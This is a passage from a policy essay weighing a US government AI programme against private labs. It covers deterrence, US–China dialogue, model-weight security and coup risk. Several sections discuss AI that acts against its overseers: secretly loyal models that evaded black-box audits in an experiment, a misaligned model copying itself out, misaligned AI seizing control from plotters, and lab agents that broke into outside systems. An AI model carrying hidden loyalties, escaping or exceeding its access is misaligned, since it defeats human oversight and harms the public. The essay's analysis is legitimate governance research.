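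States have sometimes sabotaged each other's nuclear programmes, with limited results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein then started a larger secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war, but Iran soon replaced them. Kennedy's officials discussed attacking China's nuclear plants in 1963, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb the following year. Great powers have usually tolerated a rival's bomb because they could still deter its use, but they might not tolerate a superintelligence that took that ability away.

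A classified military programme would fit badly with this kind of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to see into data centres, which the Pentagon would want to prevent. A rival that couldn't see what was happening might attack too early, or fail to notice until it was too late. War could also start without an attack on American data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

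### MIRI's comparison of a national project with private labs

Barnett and Scher describe four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. In the "US National Project", the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. "Light-Touch" is close to the present system of private labs with few rules. "Threat of Sabotage" resembles the proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues. In "Off Switch and Halt", which Barnett and Scher prefer, countries first build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and later use them. They rate the risks as follows:

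| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

On these ratings, a national project does not reduce the danger that worries MIRI most. It makes misuse less likely because fewer people can access the models, and makes war more likely because it starts an arms race and breaks international norms. Two researchers at an organisation that wants AI development halted made the ratings by judgement rather than calculation. Someone who thought alignment was fairly easy, or that a single project would take more care over it, would rate the national project better.

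Barnett and Scher also list seven things such a project would have to do: stay ahead, keep its models from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its better AI into real power over other states, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. If it had a 90 per cent chance at each task and the tasks were independent, it would succeed at all of them about 48 per cent of the time. They aren't independent, since a project far ahead of its rivals would find several of them easier, but the overall chance of success can still be poor even when the odds at each task are good.

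They don't think the present arrangement will last either, because they expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes more important to armies and economies.

### What a government could sign and inspect

*The Manhattan Trap* favours an international agreement. Only governments can make one, but they don't have to own the labs to do so. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, and member states pass laws requiring the owners to admit them. Congress could pass a similar law for data centres.

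Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a country's defences. The problem is smaller when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the state hasn't built it into many other systems. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since satellites can see huge data centres. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

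This seems too optimistic about the first test, because a lab can train a commercial chatbot and a dangerous model on the same chips. A state laboratory with its own buildings would be easier to tell apart from commercial work. If the Pentagon ran it, though, inspectors would have to enter a military site, where officials would have more secrets to protect. A civilian state laboratory might be easier to inspect than either the Pentagon or OpenAI.

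The nuclear test ban shows how verification problems can limit a treaty. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were divided over how many on-site inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would require. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer they settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and carried on testing underground. An AI treaty might likewise cover the largest data centres but leave out whatever inspectors couldn't see.

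### Objections to nuclear analogies

All three works borrow from nuclear history, which several writers think is a mistake. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the comparison is now widespread in Washington. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to how the analogy treats command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project itself. She wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

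Gibbons accepts part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. But the lab's model does harm later and indirectly, when somebody misuses it, and governments have never released a nuclear weapon for the public to use and improve. Her point about lone decision-makers counts against both kinds of developer, since nationalising a lab might only transfer that decision from its chief executive to the president.

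The historian Adam Tooze, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), objects that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project makes the situation look more orderly than it is. States built the bomb, whereas today's AI came out of private companies that made search engines and sold advertising. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) adds that a bomb project ends when the bomb works, while AI has no such end point. A Foreign Affairs article summarised in Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* points out that inspectors can track nuclear material much more easily than the ingredients of AI.

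These objections do the most damage to the case for a crash programme, because a state can't win a race that has no end. They also weaken the sabotage theory, because a saboteur needs to know which moment to prevent. *The Manhattan Trap* is less affected, because it argues against people who already believe that superintelligence would work like a decisive weapon. If those people are wrong, the paper's warning about war is much weaker, but so is their reason to race.

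### China and the talks with Washington

China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, and the country's published policy doesn't look like an attempt to reach superintelligence first. According to Transformer, the belief that China is racing to do so may rest on basic misunderstandings of its priorities. But the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, has said that the company's goal is AGI, and Beijing could be hiding a military programme. If it isn't, an American crash programme intended to beat China might prompt it to start racing.

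At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session, which took place in the United States in September alongside trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the session candid and constructive.

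On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. Beijing still says "artificial intelligence" but respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

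Officials set the next session of the China–US AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. It is unclear whether the session took place.

The plans for that session were modest but useful. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, describes hopes of agreeing on what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report and how quickly. Bessent wanted to compare ways of testing models before release. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

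A treaty is much further off. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls one "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he believes the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both remarks support the view that a bigger US lead would make cooperation easier. But Trump has promised to keep the lead, and he could refuse any deal that reduced it.

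### Do private labs already provoke the same response?

To some extent, private labs give rival states the same reasons for alarm as a government programme would. Hendrycks and colleagues say that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". If an American company came close to a decisive weapon, China would have to assume that Washington would take over the company, so most of the reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* applies to private labs as well. Chinese officials can also read about the Pentagon's contracts with the labs and the National Security Agency's use of Mythos against Chinese networks. The White House itself has linked even the civilian Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project.

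So far, though, the private race has led to talks as well as rivalry. Bessent made his remark about non-state actors while Mythos was raising fears of hacking, and criminals with a private lab's model are a danger to both governments. The two governments would find it harder to cooperate against a weapon that belonged to one of them.

The difference would probably be clearest after an accident. OpenAI's agents have broken into an Australian government health data portal as well as Hugging Face. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. If a private lab's agents were responsible, American officials could at least point to a company that had lost control of its product, order it to stop and publish its records. If the agents belonged to the National Security Agency,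 whose job includes breaking into Chinese networks, Beijing would have little reason to believe the break-in was a mistake.

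## Whether state control protects models from theft

A rival could try to steal an American model instead of bombing the data centre that holds it. Aschenbrenner thought that the labs couldn't prevent this without the government's help. If he is right, and if government agencies keep secrets better than companies do, preventing theft is one of the best reasons for a government project.

### What a thief gains

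Someone who steals a frontier model avoids the cost of training it, which is far higher than the cost of running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, because the developer can't block dangerous requests to a copy on someone else's computers.

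No one can take back a stolen copy of a model. In February 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to a model called LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted its weights online for anyone to download.

Terrorists could use stolen weights to plan an attack, and a rival state could use them to catch up, which would leave less time for safety work. In the race model's invented example, a merged American project with a lead of 0.4 over a foreign rival with an enmity of 0.5 had a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If the rival copies the weights and cuts the lead to 0.1, the project's safety level falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Some lead remains because the rival still needs chips to run and improve the model. In the model, a false report of a theft would raise the risk just as much, because the project reacts to what it believes about its lead.

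The latest models would be especially useful to a spy service. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. American officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not yet immediate or widespread.

### RAND's five security levels

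RAND interviewed 32 experts, including lab employees and government security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribing staff to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
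| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Strict limits on access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

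A lab at level 5 would exempt only copies serving users from the isolation. Even employees allowed into the room couldn't carry much data out. If a critical system broke, engineers would have to leave it broken rather than connect an outside device to repair it. The lab would buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers, or make its own.

The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are very large. If the weights take up S bytes and the hardware lets out at most R bytes per second, copying them takes at least

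t = S ÷ R

If a network limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, a thief would need about 230 days to copy a 2-terabyte model, so guards would have time to notice. The same limit would slow a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out. It would still let through about 17,000 words a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a service with hundreds of millions of customers. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to that work.

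RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that labs would probably need help from the national security community to get there. The best-equipped states know about software flaws that nobody else has found, and they often stay inside a network for years before anyone detects them. Few people outside intelligence agencies have experience of such operations. But RAND's experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the pessimists are right, a nationalised programme couldn't protect its weights either.

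### How secure the labs are now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' defences, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were not enough against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the level required.

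The labs have already had breaches. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article that also puts the labs at roughly level 3. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling firms were using models without permission. The contractors had obtained a digital key that gave them access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic closed the gap the same day, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

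The companies are hiring people from the state and adopting its methods. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its own staff (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Before its share listing, Anthropic warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try.

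A lab that sells access to its model is also vulnerable to *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts to siphon* reports that the three had not replied to requests for comment. Distillation transfers only part of what a model can do, but better guards won't prevent it because the copier never has to break into a data centre. A secret programme with no public customers would avoid most of this danger. A private lab could do the same by withholding its most capable model, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

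### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project had guards, mail censorship and an army counterintelligence service, but Soviet spies still obtained the design of the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had started giving British atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944 with the British team, and the Americans relied on Britain to vet him. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier in Santa Fe a description of the plutonium bomb.

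Theodore Hall, an American physicist who arrived at Los Alamos aged 18, contacted Soviet intelligence in October 1944 and also passed on information about the design. The two men didn't know about each other's spying.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, though this is uncertain because a shortage of uranium also held their programme back.

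The state eventually caught Fuchs by a method no company could have used. American codebreakers deciphered wartime Soviet messages that pointed to him, and he confessed in January 1950, after the Soviet test. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, and the public didn't learn what he had done until the 1990s.

Los Alamos was also more open internally than Groves wanted. Oppenheimer persuaded him that the scientists needed to discuss one another's work. These discussions helped them solve problems, but also let a spy learn about more than his own task. Stricter compartmentalisation might have limited what Fuchs and Hall could give away, but it would probably have slowed work on the bomb and hidden more mistakes.

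The closest equivalent in AI to a bomb design, which fits on a few sheets of paper, is an *algorithmic insight*, a method that makes models better or cheaper to train. A frontier model's weights are too large to memorise, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that an employee can give away some of these insights in a brief conversation. Output limits and guarded rooms do little to prevent that, so a nationalised programme would depend on its staff's loyalty about as much as a private lab does.

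### The tools taken from the National Security Agency

A more recent case involved digital secrets, which thieves can copy as easily as model weights. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA, and it released the most damaging ones in April 2017. The public still does not know who took the tools.

On 12 May 2017 attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. RAND reports that it infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's hospital and care trusts, and staff cancelled around 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. That June, NotPetya, a destructive program that used the same tool, did more than $10 billion of damage. The American government blamed the Russian military.

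The CIA lost a large collection of its own hacking tools in 2016 and found out only when WikiLeaks started publishing them the following March. A court later convicted a former employee, Joshua Schulte. The agency's internal investigation found that the unit responsible had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. The investigators wrote that the CIA might never have noticed the loss if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet. An agency ordered to beat China to AGI could easily put development ahead of security too.

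These failures don't prove that agencies are worse than companies at protecting secrets, because the world's most capable spies want what agencies hold, and successful secrecy attracts little attention. The Air Force flew its F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. The labs may also have had secrets stolen without knowing it. But moving a model into a government building would not necessarily raise its security to level 5.

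### One target or several

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. In an invented example, three equally advanced labs each have a 20 per cent chance of losing their weights to China. If the thefts are independent, the chance that China gets at least one model is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 49 per cent

A single project would therefore be safer on this measure even if its chance of theft were 40 per cent. The advantage shrinks if one lab is well ahead, because only that lab's model is worth much to China, or if the same flaw exposes all three labs.

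Forethought points out that the risk of theft from the single project might rise considerably. The project would be a bigger prize, so China would try harder to steal from it and might attack before its defences were finished. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs combined. Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, since stronger defences would stop many of the weaker thieves, while China would respond by spending more. On that view, merging the labs would do more to prevent terrorism than to preserve the lead over China.

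### Giving private labs the state's protection

The American government already imposes strict security on dangerous private property. Companies own most of the country's nuclear power plants, but federal rules require armed guards and background checks, and inspectors stage mock attacks to test the guards. Defence contractors also keep classified information under Pentagon rules, with mixed success. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft from American contractors, including Boeing.

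A plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would do something similar for AI. It was written by people who also worked on RAND's security levels. According to the plan, companies spend too little on security because others would bear most of the harm from a theft and competitors might pull ahead of a company that spent more. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months, as a foreign state would, and make the owners fix the weaknesses they found. Key lab employees would get clearances faster so that officials could warn them about threats. The government would also build and own highly secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

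Under this plan, the state would own buildings, but the labs could remain private. The government would also develop the tools before deciding whether to require them, so that the labs needn't slow down at once. The plan would still take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 proposed requirements, aims to protect against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029 and starts with facilities, hardware and workforce because these take longest to prepare. A nationalised programme would face the same construction delays, though it might get classified technology sooner. IFP notes that the government has sometimes refused to share its methods of protecting hardware from tampering.

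Labs might not accept such help voluntarily if it slowed them down. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare four ways to raise security: government-enforced legal standards, conditions on selling to federal agencies, industry certification, and voluntary cooperation. They expect only the legal standards to protect all high-risk developers against foreign states, but those standards would also burden the companies most. Conditions on federal sales would not affect any lab that could do without the government's business. Anne Neuberger, a former senior NSA official, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Gupta.

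Officials could misuse this authority. Judge Lin has found that the Pentagon unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. If the Pentagon also controlled the security clearances of Anthropic's engineers, it could threaten to withdraw those clearances in the next dispute. Mitch and colleagues would put a new institute in the Commerce Department in charge of enforcement, because that department has less reason to care how the military uses Claude.

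### The cost in openness

A lab can protect a model's weights and still let outsiders test the model by questioning it through software that doesn't let them copy it. The thousands of outside researchers in Kokotajlo's proposal could therefore still do much of their work, but the lab would have to watch them for distillation. If 10,000 researchers each had 1,600 exchanges with the model, the total would be 16 million, about as many as Anthropic says the Chinese companies collected. Researchers who study the numbers inside a model need closer access and would probably have to pass vetting and work in the secure building.

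Protecting ideas does more harm to safety research. By July 2025 OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which lets employees discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*. This is a form of compartmentalisation and carries the same risk of missed errors.

A requirement for Top Secret clearances would go further, since the government normally grants them only to citizens. According to the think tank MacroPolo, more than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China. Excluding them would make it harder for Chinese intelligence to recruit an insider. It would also remove many of the people most able to find faults in the model, and some of them might go to work for a Chinese lab.

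## Who would hold power over the finished system

Guards and isolated data centres can protect a model from theft, but the person in charge can still give it orders. If the model can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, that person may need the cooperation of far fewer people.

### Why coups have needed so many people

People who try to seize power depend on others to carry out their orders, and those others sometimes refuse. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power, but elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them held back, lawmakers got in and voted the decree down, and Yoon withdrew it after about six hours.

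In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, most of them outside mature democracies. He thinks democracies are more vulnerable to an *executive coup*, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. One example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office.

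A military coup doesn't need the support of most of the army. In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who thinks soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. A tenth of the forces may be enough if the rest don't know how many of their colleagues disapprove. Davidson argues that if 10 per cent of an automated army secretly obeyed a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter could win too. A rule that military AI should stay out of politics might therefore help the plotter.

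Accomplices can also expose a plot. In an invented example, each person involved has a 3 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 86 per cent.

### Systems loyal to one leader

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three routes to a coup, the simplest of which is to build AI that openly obeys one person. Human soldiers in the United States are harder to bring under one person's control. Officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath, unlike that of enlisted soldiers, contains no promise to obey the president. In June 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed using active-duty troops against protesters. Trump did not send them in, though he dismissed Esper that November.

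Davidson points out that it might be legal today to program military robots to obey only the commander in chief. A nationalised programme run by the Pentagon would train the model and work for the people who command the weapons, so it would be best placed to build such a force. An intelligence agency has no army, but it could help a leader find his opponents. In 1989 the East German secret police needed about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers to watch some 16 million people. AI could do much of that reading and listening, which is one reason Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance mattered.

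The head of a private lab can't openly put a loyal army on the streets, because the state would stop him, but he has more freedom inside the company. Hundreds of people now help to build a frontier model, and some would probably notice if he tried to make it serve him. Davidson says that once AI can do their jobs, one person at the top could tell obedient systems what values to give the next model, with no human researcher involved. In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced their board to take Altman back by threatening to leave. A company that no longer needed its researchers could ignore such a threat, even if they made it to stop the chief executive.

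### Hidden loyalties

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden tendency in an AI system to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Davidson worries most about someone planting one in the systems that do AI research, because those systems could pass it on to every later model, including models that run weapons or advise officials.

He told 80,000 Hours that current models weren't clever enough to hide a sophisticated agenda. But he thinks a planted loyalty is technically more plausible than a model developing secret aims by accident, because somebody would be working hard to plant it and to defeat the tests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a first experiment with planted loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models seldom found the loyalties, but checks on the training data worked well. Those checks would protect the public only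 if somebody independent of the plotter carried them out.

At a private lab, the chief executive may be the hardest insider to guard against. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that senior leaders can often override security controls and find an excuse for unusual access. It also finds that no court has tested whether American computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model they are authorised to work on. A loyalty planted in a model at a lab could also spread into the state, because the labs supply models to the Pentagon.

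An agency that trained its own models would no longer depend on private labs. Its director, or a few engineers in one compartment, would then have the opportunity to make a model secretly loyal to one person. Their colleagues might lack the clearance to compare the model's behaviour in different parts of the programme, and no rival lab could examine it in the way that OpenAI and Anthropic have examined each other's models. If the president was the one who stood to gain, the engineers could even tell one another that the model's loyalty was obedience to the chain of command.

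### Exclusive access

A leader can also gain an advantage from ordinary AI if his opponents have nothing as good. Davidson estimates that the computers used to develop a very capable model could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. Someone who secretly diverted 1 per cent of those computers would have the equivalent of at least a million brilliant people planning how to take power. Such planning could matter more than weapons in a long struggle between a president and the courts, legislature and press.

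From the start, secrecy rules would keep a classified programme's model from almost everyone outside the programme. Congress and the courts would have to use weaker commercial models, or none. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that several branches of government should have the best systems.

A private lab normally wants to sell its model, which spreads access, but it may keep the strongest version for itself or a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Such exclusive access may not last long. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post, argues that other labs will soon match Mythos and that similar abilities will eventually reach freely available models. It also warns that fewer people would then be needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. Although wide access makes it harder for a president to dominate everyone else, it also makes it easier for a small group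 to attack digital infrastructure.

Whoever used AI for a coup might also lose control of it. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to give the system a lot of power and would have few people to supervise it. If the system were misaligned, it could take over from them.

### Forethought's case against a single project

Forethought's note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Hadshar and colleagues, concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

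A merged project would have no competitor at its own level. Engineers at rival labs have the skill to recognise abuse in another lab's model, such as a secret loyalty, and a motive to expose it. Competition also gives each lab a reason to show customers that its AI serves them and not its maker. A merger would remove both safeguards and give the merged project far more resources than any one lab had.

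The rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. Competing labs have to sell their best systems or lose customers to a rival that does, but a monopolist can withhold its best system for years. By then, people may need it to run a business, check a government's claims or defend themselves against a cyberattack.

The project would also be closer to the executive. Hadshar and colleagues expect the US government to work closely with frontier AI however many labs there are, but the president and his staff have limited time and could supervise one project in detail more easily than five. The project would gain the government's resources, and each would become less independent of the other.

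Congress could require a single project to sell access and submit to checks, but Hadshar and colleagues think such rules would be less reliable than competition. A lab with rivals has to sell its models to survive, while a single project would sell access only because of a policy that could be changed. They also ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring its rules. They don't think merging the labs would do much to prevent loss of control, because China would probably speed up in response and regulation could reduce racing among American labs without a merger.

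They call the overall question "very unclear" and think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They also concede in a footnote that fierce competition could make it easier to plant a secret loyalty, since a chief executive can say there is no time for proper checks.

This argument is mostly about how many projects there are, and much less about who owns them. A private monopoly could also restrict access, and a state laboratory that opened alongside the private labs would add a centre of expertise, though one tied to the executive. The argument applies most fully to a military programme that absorbs the labs, because the president would command it from the start.

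### The case for an elected government

Forethought has also published an argument for government control. *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved so fast that the first project to build AGI could dominate every country, that project would in effect be a world government, and it would be better for a state to lead it. Companies designed their boards and share votes to run businesses, and nobody has tested them for governing people. A private AGI might obey only the chief executive. Even if the company's rules held, power would belong to its largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. The note does not claim to settle the question, because it leaves out many other considerations.

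Some company heads already answer to very few people. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Voters can remove a president, Congress can impeach him, and judges can overrule him, as Judge Lin did when she ruled for Anthropic. But elections are years apart, and courts can take months. If a leader could use AI to secure his position within weeks, voters and judges might act too late.

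The same note makes another point that favours private labs, at least on the danger of a coup. A government starts with far more force than any company, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. Nobody within the country has similar power over the government. Other countries could threaten war or cut off supplies of chipmaking equipment, but these are dangerous ways to restrain a president. A company is therefore less likely than a government to gain supreme power, though it is probably worse designed to hold it.

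That advantage depends on the state keeping some distance from the labs, which it may not do. The US government has already restricted Fable 5, threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and shown interest in owning shares. If three labs all take instructions from the White House, they provide much weaker protection than Forethought assumes. Competition between the labs may not last either. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI tends towards monopoly because models cost a huge amount to develop and little to run. He also said that the first lab to automate its research could pull far ahead of the others for a year.

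Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that neither Big Tech nor a single state would be the best developer. He suggests a partnership of companies, the United States and its allies, which he thinks could be more legitimate and harder to misuse. Allies could object if one government turned authoritarian, but the United States would have to give up some control.

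### The Church Committee

The strongest evidence against trusting intelligence agencies with such a system comes from their own files. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated what American intelligence agencies had done inside the United States. It found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over twenty years. The National Security Agency had obtained millions of telegrams, and Army intelligence had kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. The FBI had tried to ruin Martin Luther King Jr. and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

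Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's let the agencies gather political intelligence, and some encouraged it. The people who gathered it had sworn essentially the same oath to the Constitution as military officers do. The oath seems to protect best against an order to carry out an obvious coup, and it did much less to stop a programme that began as a search for foreign agents and gradually expanded to cover lawful critics.

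None of these abuses overthrew the government, and Congress eventually passed new laws in response. But it learned of the abuses partly because activists stole files from an FBI office in 1971 and journalists found sources inside the agencies. An AI system could carry out similar abuses with far fewer people who might talk. Church warned in 1975 that there would be "no way to fight back" if a dictator ever controlled the agencies' technology.

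Private ownership didn't protect Americans either. Three private telegraph companies handed over the telegrams for about three decades under a secret arrangement. A frontier lab might do the same if officials asked quietly, although Anthropic did refuse.

### What would tip the balance

The answer depends partly on how likely loss of control is. Suppose that merging the labs lowers the chance of loss of control by x, and raises the chance of a lasting seizure of power by y. If a seizure is b times as bad as loss of control, merging reduces the expected harm when

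x > b × y

If merging reduced the chance of losing control of AI by 3 percentage points and raised the chance of a seizure of power by 4 (both figures are invented), it would be worth it only if a seizure were less than three-quarters as bad as loss of control. Hadshar and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, so merging could reduce it by less than 10 points. In Gan's model, which starts from a 75 per cent risk, even a limited slowdown removed 28 points. Somebody who believed that figure, and thought a merged project would slow down, should probably accept a much higher risk of dictatorship.

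Readers of the Forethought note disagreed about whether more labs make loss of control more likely, even without a race. One argued that each additional lab adds another chance of producing a misaligned system. If each of three labs has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent. Someone replied that more labs also make more attempts at alignment, and that a single success could help everybody, for instance by giving the other labs a method to copy. That reply seems right while models are still weak enough for people to contain a failure. A later commenter thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

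Merging several labs into one project gains little if the government can protect them from Chinese spies and stop them from cutting corners while they remain separate. If it can do neither, the case for merging is much stronger. *AI centralization and the One Ring* is a deliberately one-sided warning about a single project, but it concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

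Especially in a military programme, who holds power would depend heavily on how far the armed forces have replaced people with machines by the time the programme succeeds. As long as a president needs thousands of soldiers and analysts, they can refuse his orders, whoever owns the model. If the programme's systems take over those jobs, its engineers will have decided in advance which orders the systems can reject.

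## How the design of a government programme changes the risk

Congress and the president would decide who employed a programme's engineers and what those engineers could tell outsiders. The United States has combined state ownership, military command and secrecy in different ways.

### Civilian control of the atom in 1946

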